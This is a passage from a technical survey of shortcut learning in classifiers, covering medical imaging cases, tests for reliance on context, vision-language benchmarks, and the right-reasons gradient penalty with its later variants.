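With an imbalance in either direction, the network scored higher on the original hospitals and lower on Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because the data include only 39 pneumonia images (the 95% interval for the lowest score runs from 0.552 to 0.730), but the gap in the top row is much larger than that uncertainty.

A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of the pictures from Mount Sinai and NIH. Its attribution maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. These maps come from the hospital network, although people often describe them as showing that the pneumonia network read the token. The hospital network didn't need the token. In a sample of NIH pictures, an average of 36 out of 49 regions were each enough to identify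 the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so masking the token would have left most of the context in place.

In COVID-19 datasets, an X-ray's source often perfectly predicted whether it was labeled positive. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of dataset behind many published detectors. All the positive X-rays came from a collection of journal figures and web images, and all the negative ones from NIH. Networks trained on this dataset lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, image edges and shoulders.

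The team then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative picture. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative picture and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. Only four of these swaps raised the negative picture's odds more than the marker swap did, and none lowered the positive picture's odds more.

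A classifier can rely on a shortcut and still perform well at a new hospital, because some contextual cues appear there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam even at new hospitals, and both can correlate with disease. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube. It could then do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

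### Coloured patches and nutrient gel

In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) studied a public collection of skin photographs. A coloured patch, used to calibrate colour, appears in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign pictures and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. The researchers trained a standard network, then altered the test pictures without retraining it.

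When researchers used a second network to paint skin over the patches in benign pictures, the classifier correctly called 78.8% of them benign, down from 99.9%. When they pasted patches into 361 malignant pictures, it detected 19.1% of the cancers, down from 88.6%. The classifier could usually recognise a benign lesion without the patch, but a patch usually outweighed the signs of cancer. A clinic that placed such a patch beside an undiagnosed lesion would risk the classifier missing a cancer.

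*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves exposed to a fungus. The researchers laid discs of leaf on agar, a nutrient gel, and photographed them with a camera that records many wavelengths. The network reached 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes), which looked suspicious because only about half of the exposed samples had visible spots.

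The team grouped similar attribution maps of the test pictures, which they computed with Grad-CAM, a method that scores coarse regions using the network's late layers. The network relied on the leaf for healthy samples but on the gel for infected ones, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements showed that the gel under infected leaves did reflect light differently. Accuracy fell to 81% when the researchers replaced the background with the average value of the non-leaf regions, and to 50%, which is chance, when they used the average of the whole picture.

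*Navigating Shortcuts* separates correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. The correlation with coloured patches seems to come from data collection, so better sampling could remove it. The correlation with chest tubes exists in the world, so it would remain in a larger or more representative sample.

### How to test reliance by changing the input

The patch experiment is a behavioural test: the tester changes the input to a finished network and compares the results. For a suspected background, the full procedure needs an outline of the object and four versions of each test picture:

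1. The original picture.
2. The same object on the other class's usual background.
3. The object alone, on a neutral background.
4. The background alone, with the object painted out.

The table below applies this to the cows and camels. The last column is for the classifier from the geometric skew example, which gives more weight to shape than to ground. As before, 1% of the animals are half hidden.

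| Test pictures | Background rule | Shape rule | Shape and ground combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 95% | almost 100% |
| Grounds swapped | 5% | 95% | 99% |
| Animal only | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| Ground only | 95% | 50% | 95% |

The combined classifier scores 95% on the ground alone, so it can use the ground. But swapping the grounds lowers its score by only about one percentage point, because the shape outweighs the ground except when the animal is half hidden. A high score on the context alone therefore doesn't show that the context determines the answer when the object is present.

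Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes too small to flip an answer. When a clear cow moves from grass to sand, the combined classifier's score falls by more than half, but its answer is still "cow". Nauta et al. and DeGrave et al. therefore also compared predicted probabilities or odds.

An edit can also change a classifier's answer for reasons unrelated to the context. For instance, a pasted patch might cover part of the lesion. Nauta and colleagues checked this by painting skin over the area where each patch would go, and found no comparable drop in detection. A patch might also cause errors because it is unfamiliar. When the researchers retrained the classifier on pictures without patches, pasted patches still reduced its detection of cancers from 83.9% to 51.2%. Some of the original fall to 19.1% may therefore reflect the unfamiliar combination of a patch and a cancer rather than a learned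 link between patches and benign lesions.

The choice of filling also matters, as the plant network's scores of 81% and 50% show. A network corrected to ignore the gel scored 82% on the altered pictures that produced the lower score, so they were still readable.

Testing a model on the foreground alone can reveal reliance on context only if the context is in the background. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes COVID-19 networks that still picked up the source of the data after researchers had cropped the X-rays to the lungs. When the context covers the whole picture, one option is to examine the dataset itself. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses networks that each detect one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive from the negative pictures, the property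 is available as a shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Researchers still have to test a model to find out whether it uses the shortcuts available in its dataset.

### Vision-language models

General models that answer questions about pictures learn from huge, varied collections, so nobody can list the correlations in their training data. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, worked backwards from a model's mistakes:

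1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests and collected its 11,225 errors.
2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these to a misleading feature, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases.
3. For each case, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the misleading feature and one without. For example, an umbrella might suggest rain in a sunny scene.
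4. An image generator made ten pictures of each scene, which people checked.
5. The researchers kept a case if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in at least one of three models.

This left 124 correlations, each with one original picture and ten generated pictures that contain the misleading feature. In the most common type, at 37.1%, a visually dominant object drew the answer away from the object in question. Objects that often occur together made up 33.1%. For example, a model might say that somebody walking with ski poles is skiing.

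The researchers tested 15 models, all now several generations old. Random guessing would score 40.7%.

| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the feature | Other questions from the same tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |

The first column exaggerates the problem, particularly for GPT-4o, because every original picture is one that GPT-4o had already got wrong. The generated pictures avoid that, but the last column contains different questions, so the gap also reflects differences in difficulty. The selection rule also favours large effects. The benchmark therefore shows that such errors exist in many forms and affect many models, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

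Telling GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features and then ignore them raised its score on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%. Further training helped more. After training on generated examples, a smaller Qwen model improved from 35.2% to 78.4% on correlations it had not seen in that training, but its overall performance fell by about 14 points. The researchers take this loss as a sign that the model's normal accuracy depends partly on shortcuts.

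*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text descriptions, and shows how hard it is to attribute an error to the background. The researchers took 50 photographs from each of 33 categories and used an image-editing model to place each object on 20 different backgrounds, from beaches to kitchens. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 percentage points, though some categories hardly changed and others lost more than 50 points.

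To find out why CLIP failed, the team grouped the parts of each picture into clusters, such as the bird or the water. They blocked CLIP's access to one cluster at a time and measured how much the match between picture and text weakened. If the most important regions lay mainly outside the object, they counted the error as background-driven. On the new backgrounds, these made up only 15.6% of all errors. Confusion between similar categories, such as two kinds of ape, was much more common.

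The method also casts doubt on CounterAnimals, an earlier benchmark that treats lower accuracy on unusual backgrounds as evidence that a model relies on the background. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the benchmark's easy pictures, which have usual backgrounds, and 46.6% of its hard ones, but the background-driven share was nearly the same, at 6.2% and 7.3%. Agarwal and colleagues point to differences in pose and viewpoint instead.

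These shares probably understate CLIP's reliance on context. They count only errors, so a water bird that CLIP recognises by the water counts as a success. And if CLIP normally uses the water to tell two similar birds apart, it may confuse them when the bird is moved to a kitchen, even while relying on the bird itself. The method would count that error as confusion between similar categories. Across 18 versions of CLIP and related models, the share of errors driven by the background ranged from 14% to 36% on the new backgrounds. When the researchers made the objects smaller, it rose to between 28% and 51%. The largest models were generally more accurate, but their share of background-driven errors was not consistently lower.

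### Can attribution maps reveal a shortcut nobody suspected?

Attribution maps can sometimes suggest a possible shortcut to check with a behavioural test, as in the plant case. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this systematically in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by training networks with shortcuts they had deliberately introduced.

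In one study, researchers used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to images in one class of each dataset. To confirm that a network relied on the addition, they inserted it into pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as reliant if it reassigned more than 85% of these pictures to the class associated with the addition. Networks that reassigned fewer than 10% served as the normal comparison.

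For the tag, they compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. They used a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for two random ones. The table shows the results for input gradients on pictures that contain the tag.

| Dataset | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee | 0.51 | 0.42 |
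| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps highlight the tag almost as strongly when the network doesn't use it as when it does, and for dogs slightly more strongly. A developer who sees a bright tag on such a map therefore can't tell whether the network relies on it. Three other attribution methods gave similar false alarms, and all of them did poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew to look for it.

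Detection is harder when a developer doesn't know about the tag and examines only pictures without it. For this case, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from networks that rely on the tag with maps from normal networks, reasoning that similar maps would give no warning. The similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods. The lower range is weak by the paper's scale, so those maps did differ. But a developer normally has no shortcut-free network for comparison, and a difference alone doesn't identify the tag.

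In a more direct experiment, they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Without any explanation, the median rating for a classifier that relied on a shortcut was 4. With attribution maps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model.

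Combining a warning with concept activation, which measures how strongly a concept named by the user affects a category, gave a median of 2. Every other condition had a median of 3 or higher. Concept activation also raised no false alarm about the tag, but someone has to think of the concept first, and it too failed to detect the blur.

The researchers in the plant study had several advantages over these participants. The gel was visible in every picture they examined, the 99% accuracy had already made them suspicious, and a biologist could tell them that the gel was irrelevant. They also looked for patterns across the whole test set rather than judging a few maps. Even so, the confirmation that the network relied on the gel came from replacing the background, just as it came from the marker swap for the COVID-19 networks. Maps are more useful for suggesting what a model might rely on than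 for confirming that it does.

### Proposing and testing shortcuts in text

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both steps for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a short true-or-false test in code, which can be run on every example. A statistical filter then keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.

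A correlation in the data doesn't prove that a classifier uses it, so the next step is to have GPT-4o make a small edit that removes the pattern without changing the correct label. Code checks that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks that the label still holds. If the edits lower the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern by a clear margin, averaged over many examples, the method counts the pattern as a shortcut. In a manual audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

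The main test used the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The filter kept ten patterns, including negation and word overlap, which researchers already knew about. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Both are older language models, trained here on the same data. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10 for its associated label, but neither model relied on it, so someone who looked only at the data would have wrongly concluded that both did.

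In film reviews, the filter found words that strongly predicted positive or negative sentiment, but the edits confirmed none of the 13 patterns common enough to test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment the classifier is meant to detect. A developer who penalised every strong correlation would have suppressed this signal.

The method can find only patterns that a short piece of code can express, so it misses topic, style and subtler meanings. An edit may also change something besides the target pattern, and when several patterns occur together, the method usually removes them all. The measured effect is therefore an upper limit for each pattern.

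## How does the original right-reasons method work?

Once somebody has identified the context, they can collect data without the misleading link, edit the inputs, or change what training optimises. Ross and colleagues did the last of these in 2017 by adding their penalty on input gradients to the training loss. If two rules fit the labels equally well, training then favours the one that doesn't use the context. The method works with any model whose output has a derivative with respect to its inputs, which includes all standard neural networks.

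### The three terms of the loss

An annotator supplies a mask $A$ with one row for each of the $n$ training examples and one column for each of the $D$ input features. The entry $A_{id}$ is 1 if feature $d$ should be irrelevant to the label of example $i$, and 0 otherwise. Let $\hat y_{ik}$ be the probability that the network gives to category $k$ for example $i$, and let $y_{ik}$ be 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. With $K$ categories, the loss is

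$$\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} -y_{ik}\log \hat y_{ik}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\Big(A_{id}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{id}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\hat y_{ik}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_j \theta_j^2}_{\text{weight decay}}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss used in ordinary training, summed over the examples. The last term penalizes large parameters, a standard way to reduce overfitting, and Ross and colleagues gave it a small weight, $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$.

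The middle term is new. It squares the input gradient at each marked feature, so positive and negative gradients of the same size are penalized equally. Unmarked features add no penalty. If an example's row in the mask is all zeros, the middle term is zero for that example, so annotators can mark only some of the examples.

The method uses the gradient of the summed logarithms of all the probabilities. Ross and colleagues tried several versions and found that logarithms worked better than the probabilities themselves. Summing over the categories gave slightly more stable results than using only the most probable one, perhaps because which category is most probable changes abruptly at the decision boundary.

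Gradient descent requires the derivative of the input gradient with respect to each parameter, which is a derivative of a derivative. The input gradient itself is quick to compute. Ross and colleagues compared it with LIME, a popular method that makes many altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the network's outputs. On a laptop, LIME took 1.54 seconds to explain one picture of a handwritten digit, and the input gradient took 0.000045 seconds. Training needs new explanations on every pass through the data, and for a training set of 60,000 pictures, each pass would take about 26 hours with LIME and 3 seconds with input gradients.

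### Why it shrinks gradients and does so softly

An annotator who knows which features are relevant could also ask for large gradients on them. Ross and colleagues decided against this for two reasons. First, in many models the gradient on a relevant feature should be small when the input is far from the decision boundary. If a picture obviously shows a cow, for example, a slightly clearer outline should hardly change the answer. Second, nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant feature should be, whereas the target for an irrelevant feature is zero.

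Deleting the marked features would be simpler than penalising them, but a soft penalty allows for mistakes in the masks. For example, a hasty outline of a cow may leave its tail in the background. The network can still use the tail if doing so lowers the cross-entropy by more than it raises the penalty. The same is true of the grass, so the penalty reduces reliance on the context without guaranteeing that none remains.

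The mask has a separate row for each example because a feature's relevance can vary between examples. The middle pixel may show a bird in one picture and water in the next. Using gradients also avoids having to decide what should replace the marked features, a choice that strongly affected the plant network's measured accuracy.

### A worked example with two categories

Suppose a classifier computes a cow score $s$ from a shape measure and a ground measure, and turns it into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ for "cow" and $1-p$ for "camel". Write $w$ for the weight on the ground. The two logarithms have the slopes

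$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial x_{\text{ground}}} = (1-p)\,w, \qquad \frac{\partial \log (1-p)}{\partial x_{\text{ground}}} = -p\,w$$

and their sum is $(1-2p)\,w$. The penalty for marking the ground is therefore $(1-2p)^2w^2$, multiplied by $\lambda_1$.

In a picture that clearly shows a cow on grass, both measures equal 1. A classifier with weight 2 on the ground and 0.2 on the shape gives a score of 2.2 and $p = 0.9$. Its cross-entropy on this picture is 0.105 and its penalty is $(-0.8 \times 2)^2 = 2.56$. Another classifier, with weight 0 on the ground and 2.2 on the shape, gives the same score and cross-entropy, but its penalty is zero. On this picture, the ordinary training loss is therefore the same for both classifiers, while the new loss is clearly lower for the second.

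The penalty also depends on how confident the classifier is. In the table, the ground weight stays at 2 and only $p$ changes. The last column is for the alternative that uses only the more probable category.

| $p$ | Slope of the probability itself | Penalty | Penalty using only the more probable category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 2.56 | 0.04 |
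| 0.99 | 0.02 | 3.84 | 0.0004 |

At $p = 0.5$ the penalty vanishes, even though the ground still has a weight of 2 and a change of ground affects the probability more there than anywhere else. It vanishes because the two logarithms have equal and opposite slopes, which cancel. With more categories, the penalty vanishes when the network gives all of them equal probability. An untrained network starts close to that point, so the penalty becomes strong only as the network's predictions become more confident.

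The summed version has an advantage because it is strongest on majority examples, where a network that has learned the context is confident. The version in the last column almost disappears on those examples.

But a classifier can have a low penalty on an example and still rely on the context. The optimisation can lower the penalty by reducing the ground weight or by making the prediction less certain. Changing the prediction for this cow from $p = 0.9$ to $p = 0.5$ would remove the whole penalty of 2.56 and raise the cross-entropy only from 0.105 to 0.693. Shifting the weight to the shape would lower the total loss even further, provided the network can learn the shape.

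The penalty is also local, because it measures slopes only at the training examples. In this linear classifier the ground has the same weight for every picture, so reducing it for one reduces it for all. But a deep network can respond to greenness in steps. Its output might be flat around the greenness of a meadow and around that of a desert, but jump somewhere in between. Every training picture would then have a gradient near zero for greenness, yet swapping the grass for sand would still change the answer. A small slope limits the effect of a large change only if the model is sufficiently smooth, as a proof discussed later makes precise.

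### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Developers usually choose a setting such as $\lambda_1$ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best held-out accuracy. This method fails here because the held-out data contain the same spurious correlation. In the earlier example with a noisy shape, the rule that used the ground had the higher held-out accuracy, so this method would have selected no penalty.

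Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. In most of their experiments this meant $\lambda_1 = 1000$. When they varied $\lambda_1$, test accuracy was highest in roughly this range, and a value ten times too large or too small made little difference. If the penalty is far too strong, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the network does no better than guessing.

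The figure of 1,000 is specific to the paper's set-up. If a developer stores pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, an equivalent network has gradients 255 times smaller, and the squared penalty shrinks by a factor of about 65,000. The balancing rule adjusts for this, but it is a rule of thumb, and a developer without shifted test data can't check whether the value it gives is right.

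### The experiments with masks

Ross and colleagues used small networks with two layers of 50 and 30 intermediate units, and datasets in which they knew exactly which features were context.

The first, Toy Color, consists of 5-by-5-pixel pictures in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels all have the same colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true. Either rule is enough to classify every picture, but with ordinary training the model learned the corner rule whatever its random starting values.

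When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, the network switched to the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 annotated pictures, or 5% of the dataset. With fewer annotations or a weaker penalty, the network used a mixture of both rules over a wide range of settings. Fifty annotated pictures, 0.2% of the dataset, were enough if the researchers included them in every batch (the group of examples used for one training step). With random batches of 256, more than half of the batches would contain none of those 50 pictures, so those steps would have no penalty.

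On the same dataset, a network with a mask on everything except the corners reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, whereas ordinary training needed almost 10,000. A mask on the corners instead lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. That mask forbids the corner rule, so the network has to learn the top-row rule, which Ross and colleagues suggest is harder because three different colours can appear in 24 arrangements and four matching corners in only 4.

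Iris-Cancer joins two tables of measurements. Each of its 100 rows combines 4 measurements of an iris flower with 30 measurements from a breast tumour, and the researchers paired them so that the species of the flower always matches the diagnosis. A network trained on these rows averaged 92% test accuracy over 350 random splits, but only 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test rows. After training with a mask on the flower measurements, the network was almost equally accurate with and without them.

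In this case, the input gradients showed that the network relied on the flower data, whereas LIME identified only one important feature, which came from the tumour data. Ross and colleagues think LIME does poorly here because it works best when it can hide a few meaningful parts of the input, and this table consists of continuous numbers.

The third dataset, Decoy MNIST, became a standard test for later methods. It adds a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels to a randomly chosen corner of every picture in MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. In the training set, the shade of the square depends on the digit $y$ through the formula $255 - 25y$, so a 0 gets a white square and a 9 a nearly black one. In the test set, the shade is random.

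| Training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no squares in the pictures | 98% | 96% |
| Ordinary, with squares | 99.6% | 55% (random shades) |
| With squares marked as irrelevant | – | about 96% (random shades) |

A network that used only the square would get about 10% accuracy when the shades were random, so the network that got 55% was using both the square and the digit. When the squares were marked in every training picture, the penalty restored accuracy to the level the same network reaches on pictures without squares.

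These results show that the penalty can change which rule a network learns, not just how its attribution maps look, because accuracy on shifted tests changed too. But the conditions were favourable, since the context had its own pixels or columns, the masks were exact, and the signal was easy enough for a small network to learn alone. None of these conditions would hold for a blue tint over a whole photograph or a hospital's style of X-ray.

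### Finding other rules without a mask

Often nobody can say in advance which features are context. For this case Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called find-another-explanation, which builds the masks from the networks themselves:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. For each training example, mark every feature whose gradient is at least some fraction $c$ of the largest gradient for that example. They often used $c = 0.67$, which typically marked 2% to 5% of the features.
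3. Train a new network with a penalty on the marked features.
4. Add the new network's most influential features to the mask and repeat.

In symbols, if $\theta_t$ are the parameters of network $t$ and $M_c$ is the marking in step 2, then

$$A_{t+1} = A_t \cup M_c\big[\nabla_x f_{\theta_t}\big]$$

The researcher stops when accuracy drops or the explanations no longer change. An expert then looks at the networks, which are accurate for different reasons, and picks the one with the best reasons. The expert can also focus on examples where the networks disagree.

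On Toy Color, the first network used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third did no better than guessing, as expected for a dataset with exactly two rules. On Iris-Cancer, the first network relied heavily on the flower measurements, and later ones scored lower in training but higher on the test without those measurements. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover the baseline accuracy, but in the last round the networks began to use the grey squares again in some cases.

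The outcome was less clear when the task was to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The first network was 94% accurate, but it associated "13" with Christianity and "edu" with atheism. Later networks relied on different words. Their accuracy mostly held on the training posts but was unstable on the test posts.

The procedure produces alternative classifiers but doesn't rank them. The classifier from the geometric skew example weighted the ground only 40% as heavily as the animal's shape. With $c = 0.67$, the procedure would therefore mark the shape and push the next classifier towards the ground. Someone who understands the task still has to choose the first classifier.

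The procedure also has trouble when the first network uses all the useful features at once. Ross's 2018 thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes a two-dimensional dataset with one class at the upper right and the other at the lower left, so either coordinate alone separates the classes. A network usually learns a diagonal boundary that depends on both coordinates. Step 2 then marks both for every example, which leaves the next network no unmarked feature. The 2017 paper had concluded that the procedure has covered all the possible models when explanations stop changing, but the thesis says only that it may have.

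Ross's remedy is to train several networks together and penalise similarity between their input gradients. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, develop the idea. For two networks $a$ and $b$ with input gradients $g_a$ and $g_b$, they add a penalty proportional to

$$\cos^2(g_a, g_b) = \frac{(g_a\cdot g_b)^2}{\lVert g_a\rVert^2\,\lVert g_b\rVert^2}$$

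This value is 1 if the gradients point along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. It is 0 for a network that uses only the horizontal position and one that uses only the vertical, and 0.5 for a diagonal network and a horizontal one.

They tested this on data with eight inputs and four possible rules, each based on a different pair of inputs. All four rules gave the right label throughout the training set. Ordinary networks learned a blend of the rules. So did a decision tree, a type of model that people often choose because they can read its rules. The tree was 100% accurate in training but only 54% to 77% accurate on tests in which a single rule set the label. Four networks trained together with the penalty came very close to learning the four rules separately.

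With pictures, two networks can satisfy the penalty while still relying on the same features. If a pixel is black in every training picture, a network can have a very large gradient for that pixel without losing accuracy, so two networks can make their gradients almost perpendicular just by treating such pixels differently. They can also each use alternate pixels and still respond to the same object. The researchers therefore suggest first compressing pictures into a few underlying properties and applying the penalty to those.

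### Where the idea came from

The method combines two older lines of research. One asked people to mark their reasons. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had an annotator highlight the phrases that made a film review positive or negative, about eight or nine per review. From each review $x_i$ they made contrast copies $v_{ij}$, each with one highlighted phrase deleted. They then trained a linear classifier with weights $w$ to be less sure of the copy than of the original:

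$$y_i\,(w\cdot x_i - w\cdot v_{ij}) \;\ge\; \mu$$

Here $y_i$ is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, $\mu$ is the required gap, and training allows some violations but penalizes them. In a linear classifier, the left-hand side is the deleted words' contribution to the correct answer, so the constraint increases the influence of relevant features, an option Ross and colleagues later rejected. Zaidan and colleagues could choose $\mu$ by held-out accuracy because they were trying to learn more from ordinary data and did not expect the test reviews to differ from the training reviews.

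With 1,600 training reviews, highlighting phrases raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting only half of the reviews gave 91.7%, so most of the benefit came from the first half of the annotations. Three of the four annotators timed took about twice as long per review, or slightly more, when they also highlighted phrases. Training on only the highlighted phrases made the classifier worse than ordinary training, which suggests treating human markings as hints.

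Donahue and Grauman, in *Annotator Rationales for Visual Recognition*, applied the method to images. Annotators outlined the regions that had decided their answer, such as the sink in a kitchen, and the researchers made the contrast examples by removing the visual features inside those outlines. The method beat every alternative they tried in 13 of 15 scene categories, though often by very little. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, were the first to use such markings in a neural network for text. Their network estimates how likely a person would be to cite each sentence as a reason, then gives likely sentences more weight when it classifies the document. This way of using the markings requires a specific network design and kind of data, whereas the gradient penalty doesn't change the network's design.

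The other line of research penalised slopes. In *Tangent Prop*, Simard, Le Cun and colleagues started from the fact that a slightly rotated 3 is still a 3. They calculated how a picture's pixels change as it begins to rotate, and penalised any slope of the network's output in that direction. A mask does the same with simpler directions, because each marked pixel is a direction in which the output should not change. In a small test, their network reached stable performance after 1,300 passes through the data, compared with 8,000 for a network trained on extra distorted examples. They too found that the results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty.

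Soon afterwards, Drucker and Le Cun penalised the gradient with respect to every input feature, a method known as double backpropagation. Ross shows that the right-reasons loss becomes almost identical to this if the mask is 1 everywhere and the penalty applies to the gradient of the cross-entropy. This uniform penalty can improve accuracy on new data without any human marking. Part of the benefit of a masked penalty may therefore come from making the network smoother in general, although on Toy Color the choice of mask clearly decided which rule the network learned.

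### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Input gradients are a weak measure of a feature's importance far from the decision boundary. In the table for the two-category example, the probability of "cow" has a slope of only 0.02 with respect to the ground at $p = 0.99$, although the ground still has a weight of 2. Ross and colleagues accept that other attribution methods capture this kind of importance better.

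Ross and colleagues also suggest two extensions that they did not test. One uses masks with graded weights, and the other constrains whether a feature should count for or against a category. The second would cover the asthma case, which a mask of zeros and ones cannot.

The most practical difficulty is that people can only mark features that mean something to them. A doctor can say that a column headed "asthma" should not lower the risk, but single pixels have no such meaning, and neither do the numbers many language models use to represent a word. Ross and colleagues concede that for inputs like these, the gradients can be hard to interpret and the mask hard to specify.

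## What changes when other kinds of explanation are constrained?

The penalty of Ross and colleagues combines a measure of how much the network depends on each feature with a rule that compares this measure with a person's mask. Later methods keep the same form and change the measure, the rule or both:

$$L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{explanation}}\big(E_\theta(x),\, M\big)$$

Here $E_\theta(x)$ is an explanation computed from the network, such as an attribution map, and $M$ is the mask. Gradient descent has to lower both terms, so the explanation must be differentiable with respect to the network's parameters.

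### Contributions instead of slopes

An input gradient measures how fast the output changes with a feature. A feature's contribution measures how much of the output came from it. The toy model in the first section computed its cow score as 0.2 times shape plus 3 times greenness. In a picture with a greenness of 0.8, the slope for greenness is 3 and its contribution to the score is 2.4. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) penalise contributions of this kind, using a method they call contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP).

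The user names a group of features $S$, such as the pixels of a coloured patch. At each layer, the algorithm splits every value into a part that comes from the group and a part that comes from everything else, then passes both parts on to the next layer. At the end it has split the network's scores in two:

$$g(x) = \beta_S(x) + \gamma_S(x)$$

The loss penalises the absolute difference between the group's contribution, $\beta_S(x)$, and a value that the user supplies, which is usually zero.

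CDEP computes this split in the same forward pass as the prediction, so training doesn't need the derivative of a derivative. According to Rieger and colleagues, gradient penalties more than double the memory needed for training, while CDEP adds only a small constant amount. A developer can also keep the early layers of an existing network fixed and retrain only the last ones.

The user can also constrain combinations of features. On a dataset of handwritten digits where colour was a misleading cue, the researchers set the target contribution of each individual pixel to zero. The network could then use only combinations of pixels, which carry the digit's shape. A mask over a region can't impose this constraint, because colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

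Their main test used the skin photographs in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. A program marked the patches by finding segments whose colour differed from typical light skin. On test pictures without patches, the AUC was 0.87 after ordinary training and 0.89 with CDEP. Leaving out every training picture with a patch gave 0.88, so CDEP improved only slightly on this much simpler remedy. The original penalty reached only 0.75, but memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and kept them from searching widely for good settings.

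### Grad-CAM and influence functions

A convolutional network, the most common kind of image network before transformers, holds a stack of small maps in its late layers. Each map shows where some learned pattern appears in the picture. Grad-CAM weights each map $U_c$ by $\alpha_c$, the average gradient of the category's score with respect to that map, then adds the maps and sets negative values to zero:

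$$\text{Grad-CAM} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c \alpha_c\, U_c\Big)$$

Schramowski and colleagues penalised this map, instead of the input gradient, wherever a biologist had marked the nutrient gel in their plant pictures. The penalty therefore acts on patterns the network has already assembled, not on single pixels. But the map is coarse, and software has to enlarge it to the size of the picture, which blurs the edges of small patches.

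In 2021, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, in *Right for Better Reasons*, started from a different question: how would the trained network have differed if a training picture had been slightly different? A classical statistic called the influence function gives an approximate answer:

$$H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell$$

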